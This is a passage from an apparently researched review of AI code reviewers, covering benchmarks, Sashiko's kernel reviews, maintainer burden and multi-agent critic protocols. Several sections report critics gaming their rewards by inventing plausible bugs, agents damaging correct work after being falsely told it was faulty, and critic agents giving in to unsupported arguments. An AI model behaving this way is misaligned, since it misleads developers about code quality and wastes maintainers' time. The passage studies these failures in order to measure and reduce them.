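These results concern models from 2024, short snippets, and bugs with a single identifiable location in the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI later trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the diff. Further training for code review made the comments more precise.

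OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes one unit of effort and a false alarm wastes one more. A bug that would cause 10 units of work is worth reporting if the critic assigns at least an 18% probability that it is real. For a bug that would cause 2 units of work, the probability should be at least 67%.

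At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, although it uses the same underlying model that writes Codex's code and might miss the mistakes that model makes.

These percentages are only a rough measure of precision. Authors may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing, or ignore a correct one. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed that Codex was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct.

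OpenAI uses different settings for critics that check code during training than for critics that review code for developers. False alarms during training don't waste developers' time, so Trębacz and colleagues accept overly sensitive checks in order to catch more mistakes. They warn against using one critic for both purposes.

### Requests for explanations and fixes

Most teams prompt a general-purpose model instead of training their own critic. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that asking models to explain each fault carefully and propose a fix made them reject more correct code.

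Five models received short Python programs in matched pairs, one correct and one buggy, together with a written requirement. They could not run the code. Under one prompt, the models had to say only whether the program met the requirement, yes or no. Under another, they also had to give a reason. Under the fullest prompt, they had to give a verdict first and then, if it was no, an explanation and corrected code.

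GPT-4o, a model from 2024, changed the most. On one set of 164 pairs, the simple prompt led it to reject 43 of the correct programs and accept 4 of the buggy ones. With the fullest prompt, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones. Most of the other models also rejected more correct code when asked for a fix, though the increase was smaller. Asking only for a reason sometimes reduced the number of correct programs rejected.

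Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of them, the model claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14%, the model relied on a condition that was not in the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so an instruction to ignore trivial matters would not have removed many of these false alarms.

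The fullest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have led GPT-4o to reject the code. The request alone seems to have lowered its threshold for rejecting code. None of the prompts told a model to be hostile or to assume that a bug was present, so the study doesn't measure the effect of an openly adversarial role. But it counts false alarms, which Braz and colleagues' experiment with human reviewers did not, and it shows that a change of wording can raise recall while adding disproportionately many false alarms.

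### What survived newer models and corrected labels

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the study with six current models after checking the test material. The largest of the three benchmarks, MBPP, had serious faults. Its released tests defined the checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. Its 533 pairs covered only 91 tasks, and more than half of its buggy programs did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors that the prompts told the models to ignore.

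After removing programs with doubtful labels and adding Java versions of one benchmark, Farrag had 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. Further checks showed that 79 of the 424 failed on some valid input, many of them only in unusual cases such as very large numbers. One round of checks on programs that the models had rejected confirmed 39 new defects, 29 of which a model had already named in its review.

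| Share of correct programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, audited programs | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, after removing the further defects | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

All six models still rejected more of the audited correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, and the proportional rise was similar to the original one. But the newer models rejected far fewer correct programs to begin with, so a similar proportional rise meant many fewer false alarms. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the models, because Farrag's settings and system prompt also differed from the original ones.

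The final row may be slightly too favourable, because the search for further defects concentrated on programs the models had rejected. Still, much of what looked like overcorrection was correct criticism of a faulty answer key.

The effect may shrink as models become more capable, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. On the audited programs, the fuller prompt raised false rejections by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The rise was 2.1 points for a larger Qwen model and 8.3 points for a smaller one.

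Asking for more detail barely improved detection. With the corrected labels, the models accepted 1.0% of buggy programs under the simple prompt and 0.8% under the full one. These were easy bugs in short functions, so there was almost no room to improve. When a model correctly rejected a program, however, it also gave the developer a fix that passed the task's tests 93% of the time.

If one program in a hundred were faulty and the corrected rates held, about 86% of the programs rejected under the full prompt would be correct, compared with nearly 80% under the simple prompt.

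### Why a critic invents bugs

A critic that is rewarded for each fault it reports, and not penalised for false ones, scores best by reporting everything. CriticGPT's reward was better designed, because the contractors who rated its critiques were told to prefer accurate and concise ones. But a contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, so a plausible invented bug can still earn a good rating. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, so rewarding a model for catching bugs can also encourage it to invent them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of models that look for errors in scientific code, therefore reports a false-positive rate with every recall figure.

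Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race* that it is not enough to reward only bugs that a program can confirm. They trained two small code models on Python functions, half of them correct. A model could call a function correct and receive a fixed reward *b*, whether or not it was right. Or it could call the function buggy and name an input on which it fails, receiving *r* if a check confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise.

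Let *p* be the share of a model's proposed inputs that pass the check before this training starts, and *r* the reward for an input that passes. On a buggy function, trying to show the bug earns *pr* on average, while calling the function correct earns *b*. If *pr*/*b* is well below 1, the model learns to call buggy functions correct. When Bottman and Oblomkov set this ratio to 2, the models recognised correct functions about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, where the reward for a confirmed bug was roughly four times the reward for answering "correct", the models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

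This happens because training on one function also changes the model's answers to others. Each reward for exposing a bug makes the model a little more likely to answer "buggy" for every function. If the reward is large enough, this effect outweighs what the model learns from correct functions, where answering "buggy" earns nothing. The experiment used small models and simple bugs, so the exact ratios won't apply to a commercial reviewer, but it shows that the size of the reward matters even when the check is perfect.

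A prompt can push an untrained critic the same way. In one set-up that Pereira and colleagues tested, a second prompt tells the model that its previous review probably missed important bugs. It tells the model to keep any issue it is unsure about, but to return an empty list, which is the right answer for correct code, only if it is "absolutely certain" that there are no bugs.

Models also respond to cues unrelated to the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code, and varied only the wording around the code. On a task about unit tests, one distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77% to 63%.

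Fixing an invented bug can introduce a real one. Farrag's models proposed fixes for programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, and 29% of those fixes failed the tests or did not run. Coding agents may also act on false criticism. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents wrongly told that their work was faulty damaged it in up to 60% of runs.

### Training and prompting choices that limit invention

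The most direct remedy is to make the critic prove its claims. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a model that learns to write tests instead of comments and is rewarded for tests that separate correct fixes from incorrect ones. A test that fails on all code, like a critic that objects to everything, would not separate them. *ExecuCritic* (2026), a separate system, ties the critic's reward to the results of running the code. Its developers saw no sign that the critic had learned to exploit the reward. However, the method needs a runnable test for every training example, and many of reviewers' judgements have no such test.

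Another approach trains the critic on the difference between faulty and repaired code. In *CIVER* (2026), a verifier scores each criticism before and after the code is edited. Training rewards a large change in the score when the edit repairs the alleged bug, and penalises a change when the edit is unrelated. The reasoning is that a real criticism should no longer apply once the bug is fixed, whereas an invented one has no bug to fix. The system told defective code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs and failed to do so in the other 23%.

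Teams can also filter comments after the critic writes them. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a filter that checks whether a comment fits the code it refers to. On projects at the software company Atlassian, it detected invented comments with a precision and recall of 0.85. A comment can fit the code and still be wrong about how the program behaves, so the filter catches only some false alarms.

A team that only writes prompts has fewer options, but some take almost no effort. It can tell the critic that finding no bugs is an acceptable result, and ask for serious bugs rather than every possible issue. It can also ask for more investigation instead of more objections. In Yang and colleagues' tests, prompts that encouraged agents to explore the code improved bug detection by up to 5.8%, at 10% higher cost. Jin and Chen suggest making the critic cite the part of the requirement that the code violates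 and give an input that shows the failure.

The critic then has to run that input on the submitted program. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, which was allowed to run code. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 that the audit had labelled correct, or 18%. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. These runs could show whether the fix worked, but not whether the submitted program had been broken.

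## Serious bugs that had passed human review

Farrag's test programs were short functions, not changes that a project's reviewers had approved. Results from 2026 cover two collections that include bugs reviewers missed in real projects: CRBugBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, and a set of 1,000 Linux kernel bugs that the developers of Sashiko, an AI reviewer, used to test it.

### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

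CRBugBench has 1,000 review tasks from 98 public GitHub projects and 800 from two large private codebases at one company. Half the public tasks concern bugs that reviewers pointed out and authors addressed before merge, and the other half concern bugs that escaped review. Yang and colleagues collected the escaped bugs from 57,725 merged fixes with a matching issue (a written report of the problem). They sampled fixes from each project, removed those that did not repair a bug, and traced the remaining 10,784 back through the lines that each fix deleted or changed. They kept up to 12 of the most clearly traceable bugs per project, then filtered these to 689 and drew the final tasks from them.

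This method can't trace a bug if the fix only adds lines, as when a developer adds a forgotten permission check, because it relies on the lines that a fix deletes. The benchmark therefore probably contains too few forgotten checks, even though Chromium OS reviewers often missed them.

Each agent received the project as it was before the change, the change itself and the author's description of it. The researchers had deleted all later history, so the agent could not look up the fix. The agent listed its findings in order of severity. Three language models then voted on whether any finding described the known bug, and their votes agreed closely with the researchers' judgement on a sample of 40 reviews. In a separate check of 40 bugs, the researchers judged that 37 were concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected.

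### What the agents found

The table shows the share of known bugs that appeared among an agent's first five findings.

| Model | Bugs caught by people before merge | Escaped bugs | Average cost of a review (escaped bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $3.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $2.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.72 |
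| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.26 |

The best agent found almost two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and Opus 5 from July, so progress was fast. Today's agents may do better, since Opus 5 now has a successor, Opus 5.5, which Farrag has tested on other material.

Every model did worse on bugs that had passed human review than on bugs that people had caught. Bugs that are hard for people to find therefore tend to be hard for models too, and an agent's score on human-caught bugs overstates what it would add to human review.

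Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs across both halves of the public benchmark. Human reviewers caught 50% by construction, and the reviewers and agent together caught 82.1%. The combined figure is the reviewers' 50% plus the agent's 64.2% of the half they missed, so it depends on the share of bugs that reviewers catch. In a project whose reviewers already caught 80% of the known bugs, the same agent would raise the total to about 93%. Yang and colleagues report finding similar numbers of caught and escaped bugs, but that ratio depends partly on their filters.

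The results also argue against letting the agent replace the reviewers. It missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught.

Like other tests on historical bugs, CRBugBench is of little use for measuring false alarms. On changes with an escaped bug, Opus 5 made 6.8 comments on average, and only about one in ten described the known bug. The researchers did not check whether the other comments were correct.

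Suppose one approved change in fifty contains a bug that the reviewers missed. An agent that finds 64.2% of these bugs would catch one bug in about every 78 reviews. If clean changes cost as much to review as faulty ones, each bug caught would cost roughly $260. Someone would also have to read up to 390 comments for each bug caught, which would take 13 hours at two minutes per comment. The reading would probably cost more than the model, but both costs are small compared with the damage a serious bug can do.

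### Severity, size and private code

Yang and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how features of the bug and the change affected an agent's chance of finding the bug. With other features held constant, the odds of finding a bug were 1.9 times as high if it was severe. The researchers think this is because developers train and instruct agents to concentrate on serious problems.

Bugs were harder to find in larger changes. When a change was one standard deviation larger, the odds of detection fell by about 40%, so an agent that found 70% of the bugs in changes of average size would find about 58% in the larger ones. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and settings. The size of the whole project made no detectable difference.

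An agent's odds of finding a new bug in a change were about half as high when the change was a bug fix as when it added a feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and overlooks what else it might break. Human reviewers of Chromium OS, by contrast, did better on bug fixes. The two studies cover different kinds of bug, but people may be especially useful for reviewing fixes.

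Compared with agents, human reviewers were relatively good at catching maintainability problems and relatively bad at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. The benchmark may exaggerate their weakness on severe bugs. Severe bugs that escape review are usually reported, while minor ones may never be, so the escaped bugs in the benchmark are likely to be more severe than escaped bugs in general.

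The agents' detection rate was up to 25.5% lower on the private codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, which accounted for about a fifth of the gap. The rest required a reviewer to know the project, read distant files or run the program. Yang and colleagues think the agents also lacked specialist knowledge of the company's products. Training data may also explain some of the gap, because the models may have seen the public projects, including some of the fixes, but can't have seen the private code. The study did not measure this effect.

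The public results are therefore probably too optimistic for a team with private code. Yang and colleagues recommend that each team build a test from its own history and leave review entirely to agents only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

### Right file, wrong diagnosis

Yang and colleagues followed the six strongest models through their reviews and found that the agents usually looked at the faulty file even when they missed the bug. They looked at the file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. In about 15% of all reviews, an agent looked at the file but didn't comment on it, and in another 24% it commented on something other than the known bug. Opus 5 overlooked the file less often, but it still often commented on the right file without describing the bug.

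Some agents missed bugs because they accepted what the author had written. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the change contained a faulty condition. A code comment and the author's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and every model judged the condition correct. In a task from Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

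Agents could often have tested such claims, but they spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running code. In one exception, Opus 5 reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos. The model fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them and found that it worked on only two of nine livestream pages. The other models missed this bug.

Better search tools would do little to help a critic avoid these failures, because the agents already had the relevant code. Similarly, the human reviewers saw an unchecked number but did not think of entering a negative one.

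### Sashiko

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. Its developers send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where others review them. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, March 2026) announced an AI system that reviews every patch sent to the main list and several other lists. Gushchin works at Google, which pays for the computing.

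The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* documentation describes eleven stages. The first seven examine the patch from different angles:

1. the purpose of the patch and any flaws in its overall design
2. whether the code does what the author's message claims
3. the path the program takes when it runs, including errors it fails to handle
4. memory and other resources that the code fails to release or uses after release
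5. conflicts between parts of the program that run at the same time
6. security flaws
7. mistakes in how drivers control hardware

Stage 8 merges duplicate findings. Stage 9 checks each remaining concern against those that earlier stages dismissed. If one stage reported a missing check and another concluded that the check was unnecessary, the system has to settle the conflict by looking at the code, and it drops the concern if the objection holds. Stage 10 tests the remaining concerns again, removes false alarms and estimates severity. Stage 11 writes up the rest in a polite email.

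The design resembles the scenario-based reading of the 1990s, in which each reader followed a different procedure, but adds a critic that attacks the findings. In stages 9 and 10, the critic can only remove findings, so it may improve precision but can't recover a bug that the first seven stages missed.

Sashiko's developers tested it on the bugs fixed by the latest 1,000 kernel commits that had a tag naming the earlier, buggy commit. They did not filter this set. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs. Gushchin told the kernel list that the figure had been in the low 30s a couple of months before, and credited the rise to better models and to changes in the review stages and prompts. Gushchin also noted that no reviewer could reach 100%, because some of these bugs, such as obscure build failures and performance problems, are difficult or impossible to spot by reading the code.

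This result is not directly comparable with the 64.2% for Opus 5, because Yang and colleagues removed bugs they considered badly documented or wrongly traced. It still supports their main finding, since a different system, tested on independent material, found about half of the bugs that had escaped review in a project with demanding reviewers.

All 1,000 bugs had passed human review, which is why the documentation calls Sashiko "in some sense" better than human reviewers. But people would score zero on such a set whatever their skill. To compare the two, we would also need to know how many bugs Sashiko would have missed among those that people caught.

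The documentation's only information about false alarms is that limited manual checks put the rate "well within 20% range", and that most of them were debatable. Sashiko can also produce different findings when it reviews the same patch twice, so a single clean run is not strong evidence that a patch has no bugs.

### What kernel developers say about it

Within days of the announcement, Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers in the same area objected, according to *The role of LLMs in patch review*, by the news site LWN. Morton (2026) suggested that a patch's author wait a day, read the AI review and prepare a new version if needed. He added that a lot would depend on how useful authors found the comments.

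The two maintainers also disagreed about how to count false alarms. As Exelbierd (2026) recounts in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Morton estimated that about 60% of the reviews pointed to an actual bug. Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment. Suppose ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of the reviews have one correct comment while the other four have none. Then 60% of the reviews point to an actual bug, but only 6 of the 30 comments (20%) are correct, and patch authors have to deal with all 30.

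Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so some of its correct comments are about old bugs that someone other than the patch's author introduced. According to LWN's summary of Exelbierd's data, most reviews contain no such comments, but those that do often have several. These comments are useful to the project but can be a nuisance to an author waiting for approval of a small change.

Developers have had very different experiences with Sashiko. In *Stop false review statements*, a discussion from May 2026, one developer complained of "useless noise" and refused to count its output as a review. Another had seen it find many real bugs in patches that people had already marked as reviewed, and trusted it "significantly more than human reviews". Tso (2026), in the same discussion, compared Sashiko with an automated testing service that Intel had run for years. Developers had accepted that service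 because its reports were useful and it raised few false alarms, and the developers of the ext4 file system had decided to treat Sashiko the same way. Krummrich (2026) found its comments good on C, the kernel's main language, but not quite as good on Rust.

These accounts come from people who chose to write in, and each describes one part of the kernel, so they can't establish an overall false-alarm rate. They suggest that the rate varies by area, so a maintainer whose code Sashiko reviews poorly could reasonably reject a tool that a colleague finds indispensable.

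In the LWN comment *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026) raised a more basic problem with the 53.6%. A reviewer could catch half the existing bugs and still make the code worse if developers introduced new bugs while responding to its false alarms. Another reader replied that, in their experience, Sashiko's definite bug reports were rarely wrong and its tentative comments were weaker. Farrag's study gives some support to iabervon's concern, since 29% of the fixes that models proposed for correct programs did not work. A test on old commits can't show whether false alarms lead to new bugs in the kernel, because nobody acts on the comments.

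The Linux kernel project has nonetheless moved towards more AI review. In July, during a dispute over Sashiko, the kernel's creator Linus Torvalds said Linux was not an anti-AI project and called AI a useful tool, according to Ferreira (2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). By October the project was also using AI code review with Meta's help, according to Posch (2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*).

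### Searches of released code

A critic can also look for bugs in code that a project released long ago. Any bug it finds there was missed in review, and usually in years of testing and use as well.

People have searched the Linux kernel this way on a large scale. In September 2026, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* reported on a graph by kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman that showed a steep rise in CVEs, the public records of known vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reported that the number was approaching 2,000 per release and attributed the rise to people searching the code with AI.

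These numbers make it hard to argue that human review had already found nearly everything, but they measure how good the critics are much less well than a benchmark would. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the searches missed, and a count of confirmed ones leaves out the false reports that maintainers had to reject. The total also depends on how much time and money went into the search. With the same resources, people searching the same code by hand would have found more bugs too, although probably not as many.

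The searchers also keep finding the same bugs. Projects normally keep a reported vulnerability secret until a fix is ready, so that attackers don't learn of it first. In December the kernel project changed its rules so that bugs found by AI go through the public process instead. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that AI tools were finding the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delayed the fix. If one searcher's tool can find a bug, an attacker's tool probably can too. Because of this overlap, a second AI search may also add much less than the first.

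### The cost of false reports

An AI tool can write a convincing bug report in minutes, but a maintainer may need an hour to show that it is wrong. If one report in ten is correct, the maintainers spend nine hours on false reports for each real bug. The person who sent the reports does almost none of this work and may gain publicity from the correct one.

In *Exit Music for a Film*, Bassi (2026) describes a year of low-quality AI contributions to GNOME, a Linux desktop environment that depends heavily on volunteers. By the end of it Bassi had had enough, and the security reports were the worst part. Some came with patches, logs or demonstrations of the attack, but the text was so bad that a reader had to ignore it to find out what the report was about. According to Bassi, all of the senders wanted a CVE to their name. This is one person's account, from an open opponent of AI in software development,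 and Bassi doesn't say how many of the reports were correct. It does show that a demonstration, which should make a report easier to check, is of limited help if the sender hasn't tried to explain the problem.

Stoakes gave up reviewing duties in memory management in November, according to *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (Tom's Hardware). The cause was bad AI-written patches, not Sashiko's comments, but both take up the same few people's time. A project that loses an experienced reviewer may let through more bugs than a critic can catch.

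There are signs that the burden can ease. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes outnumbered AI bug reports that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Maintainers still have to review each fix, but a good one saves them from writing it themselves. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than writing code has. If they are right, a critic helps only if it saves reviewers more time than they spend on its false alarms.

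A critic inside a team has an advantage over an outsider with a bug-finding tool because the team has to deal with its own false alarms, which gives it a reason to filter them before anyone else sees them.

### How much of this is due to the adversarial role

The agents in CRBugBench used the standard review instruction from GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, which encourages a model to report only important findings. They were not adversarial critics, yet a capable model with this instruction found 64.2% of the escaped bugs. An adversarial critic would have to find more than that to show an advantage over ordinary AI review.

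Extra effort alone can also raise detection a lot. When Yang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna from the lowest to the highest setting, the share of bugs it found rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Asking for a fuller list of findings helped several older models but made little difference to Opus 5.

Sashiko has more of the features of an adversarial critic, but its results don't isolate the effect of those features either. Its rise from the low 30s to the low 50s reflects the combined effect of new models, kernel-specific prompts and a new sequence of stages. A cleaner test would run the same model seven times with one general instruction, pass the results through the same final stages and compare the bugs found with Sashiko's. Perspective-based reading has had mixed results, so we can't safely assume that Sashiko works because of its seven angles.

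The agents' mistakes are a better guide to where an adversarial instruction might help. In the Selenium task, the models accepted what the author said about the code. A critic could try to refute that description by finding an input on which the code does something else. It could also run the code on that input, as Opus 5 did with the archived web pages, instead of reasoning about it. This instruction would address a failure that the researchers observed, whereas a general order to find more faults might only add comments on files that the agent had already misunderstood.

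To test it, researchers would need to count false alarms as carefully as bugs found. In a mailing-list exchange with Stoakes, Gushchin wrote that AI review badly needed better benchmarks for false alarms, and suggested collecting kernel commits that experts had certified as perfect. Stoakes was not sure any such commits existed. Researchers could do without them by giving an ordinary AI reviewer and an adversarial one the same recent patches and equal budgets, then having maintainers judge every comment without knowing which reviewer wrote it.

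## Adding a second agent to check the first

Sashiko's last stages try to refute what its earlier stages found. In Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review protocol, a separate critic agent does this.

### The Adversarial Review protocol

A main agent writes the code, a reviewer looks for faults in the code, and a critic looks for faults in the review. They work in this order:

1. The main agent writes a version of the code, or of a plan for it, and logs what has changed since the last version.
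2. The reviewer reads it and writes a review that either approves it or asks for changes.
3. A newly started critic reads the code and the review. It checks whether each reported problem is a real bug and whether the reviewer missed any, then agrees or disagrees.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a new review and the critic reads that. They can repeat this for up to five rounds, and nobody edits the code in the meantime.
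5. Once they agree, the main agent edits the code to address the review, and the reviewer starts again on the new version.

The process ends early only if the reviewer finds nothing wrong on the first reading and the critic agrees at once. If the critic objects and is then persuaded, the main agent still has to revise the code, on the reasoning that code is not ready if the reviewer and critic had to discuss it. Because this rule could make the process run for a long time, Qiu and Gill capped the number of revisions in some tests.

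Freezing the code during the discussion stops the main agent from acting on a false alarm before the critic can refute it.

### Six methods on LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems with hidden tests. Qiu and Gill used 105 of the problems, including 57 hard ones, and ran every method on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Who checks the code | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved (of 57) |
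|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nobody | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | The agent that wrote it | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Single reviewer | One other agent | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | Two agents working separately | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | Three reviewers and a meta-reviewer | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | A reviewer and a critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

In MARS (Multi-Agent Review System), three reviewers work without seeing each other's reviews. Each accepts or rejects the code, gives its reasons and rates its own confidence from 1 to 5. A meta-reviewer, instructed to weigh the evidence rather than count votes, then decides. If the meta-reviewer rejects the code, the author revises it, and the process can repeat once.

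The MARS figures above come from Qiu and Gill's results table. Their text instead gives 85% and 43 hard problems solved, which would tie MARS with Adversarial Review on hard problems. But they also write that MARS solved three more hard problems than a single reviewer and that Adversarial Review beat MARS by 5 percentage points. Only the table's figures match both differences.

Adversarial Review solved about five more of the 105 problems than MARS and about ten more than the agent with no review. The gap of five could easily be due to chance. The gap of ten is more convincing, but the critic may not be the cause. With one or two ordinary reviewers, the main agent revised its code only once. MARS and Adversarial Review could both send the code back again, and they were the only methods that did better than no review.

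### False consensus

LiveCodeBench measures whether the finished code works. To test the reviews themselves, Qiu and Gill used 100 pull requests from SWE-PRBench, where a language model compares an agent's comments with those of the human reviewers. Nobody edited the code in this test, and Adversarial Review came last.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, revised instructions | 0.533 |
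| Two reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Single reviewer | 0.495 |
| Adversarial Review, original instructions | 0.457 |

Qiu and Gill describe two reviews that went wrong. In the first, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug. A formatting step then turned each point into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. The review's F1 score was 0.250.

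In the second, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a concern, which Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. MARS caught the same bug, with an F1 of 0.667 versus 0.286 for Adversarial Review.

Qiu and Gill use the term "false consensus" for cases where the agents agree on a claim that the code does not support. The protocol makes this more likely because the discussion ends only when the critic agrees. False consensus is particularly misleading for a developer who sees only the final review, since two agents appear to have checked it independently.

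They then changed the instructions so that disagreements had to be settled with code. The critic could agree with a finding, cite code that contradicted it, or call it doubtful without having such code. If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise or drop the finding. If the critic only had doubts, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed or refuted the bug. The reviewer could no longer drop a finding just because the critic had called it speculative.

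The new rule addresses the second failure more directly than the first. The reviewer's instructions now require it to include any missed bug the critic adds, so it can't argue the critic out of a real bug. But the critic doesn't have to cite code for the bugs it adds or give evidence when it agrees with a weak finding. A critic that agrees too readily could still lead to many speculative comments.

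The rise from 0.457 to 0.533 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Qiu and Gill wrote the new rule after studying failures on SWE-PRBench and then tested it on the same benchmark. The other methods were not revised this way, and the lead over two ordinary reviewers is only 0.03 on 100 pull requests.

### Fixing real issues

The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real GitHub issues for agents to fix. Qiu and Gill used the original instructions for it, so the revised rule remains untested on new material. Adversarial Review fixed 75.2% of the issues, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for an agent with no review. That is 18 more issues than with no review, but Adversarial Review also used about 4.5 times as many tokens, the units of text by which developers usually pay for a model. Qiu and Gill did not test a single agent with the same budget.

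In one task, clearing a chart in the plotting library Matplotlib also erased the settings that hid some of its labels. MARS and the unreviewed agent both added code to restore the settings afterwards. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic objected. The main agent then removed the step that erased the settings, and its patch was the only one to pass the hidden tests.

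In another task, the critic failed to object when the reviewer raised a question outside the task. The issue was a request for one new option for writing tables in Astropy, an astronomy library, but the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the read function separately. The main agent added a new read function and removed an existing setting, and its patch failed. The agent with no review made a smaller change that passed.

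### More rounds

Reviewers given another round can also report more weak findings. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 texts, ten of which were code, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review them. In one set-up, the reviewer then sent questions to an author agent, and a second reviewer read the answers and reviewed the text again.

The second round raised recall from 53% to 61%, but false alarms per text rose from 5.2 to 8.5. It produced about nine new false alarms for each new error it found, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. F1 was lower still, at 0.263, when the second review started from scratch, without the questions and answers. Song thinks the first round finds the easier errors, and that a reviewer who then has to find something new starts to invent problems.

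In a pilot, some reviewers also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the text. Telling them to stop helped only a little.

Song's scoring is somewhat harsh on the second round because it counts repeated reports of the same error against precision. Even without the repeats, precision falls from about 34% to 26%. The second round could only add findings, so the study is less informative about a critic whose job is to remove them.

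### More agents

Yang and colleagues made a larger comparison on real bugs, using CRBugBench. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol alone, alone with a prompt that asked for a fuller list of findings, and in five arrangements with more than one agent. The table shows the share of known bugs among the first five findings, with the average cost of a review in brackets.

| Set-up | Bugs caught by people before merge | Escaped bugs |
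|---|---|---|
| One agent | 65.6% ($1.50) | 49.0% ($2.03) |
| One agent, asked for a fuller list | 71.3% ($1.36) | 54.0% ($1.81) |
| A second agent improves the first review | 67.1% ($3.10) | 52.0% ($4.14) |
| Three reviews merged | 68.0% ($5.14) | 53.6% ($7.48) |
| Five reviews merged | 70.4% ($8.07) | 53.6% ($11.47) |
| Three reviews by different models merged | 66.8% ($5.57) | 52.8% ($6.91) |
| One agent delegates to sub-agents | 61.9% ($5.24) | 55.0% ($7.63) |

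On average, multi-agent setups found 2.8 percentage points more bugs than one agent, at 3.68 times the cost. Asking for a fuller list added about 5 points and slightly reduced the cost. Only the sub-agents found more of the escaped bugs than that, by one point at more than four times the cost. They also did worse than one ordinary agent on the bugs people had caught.

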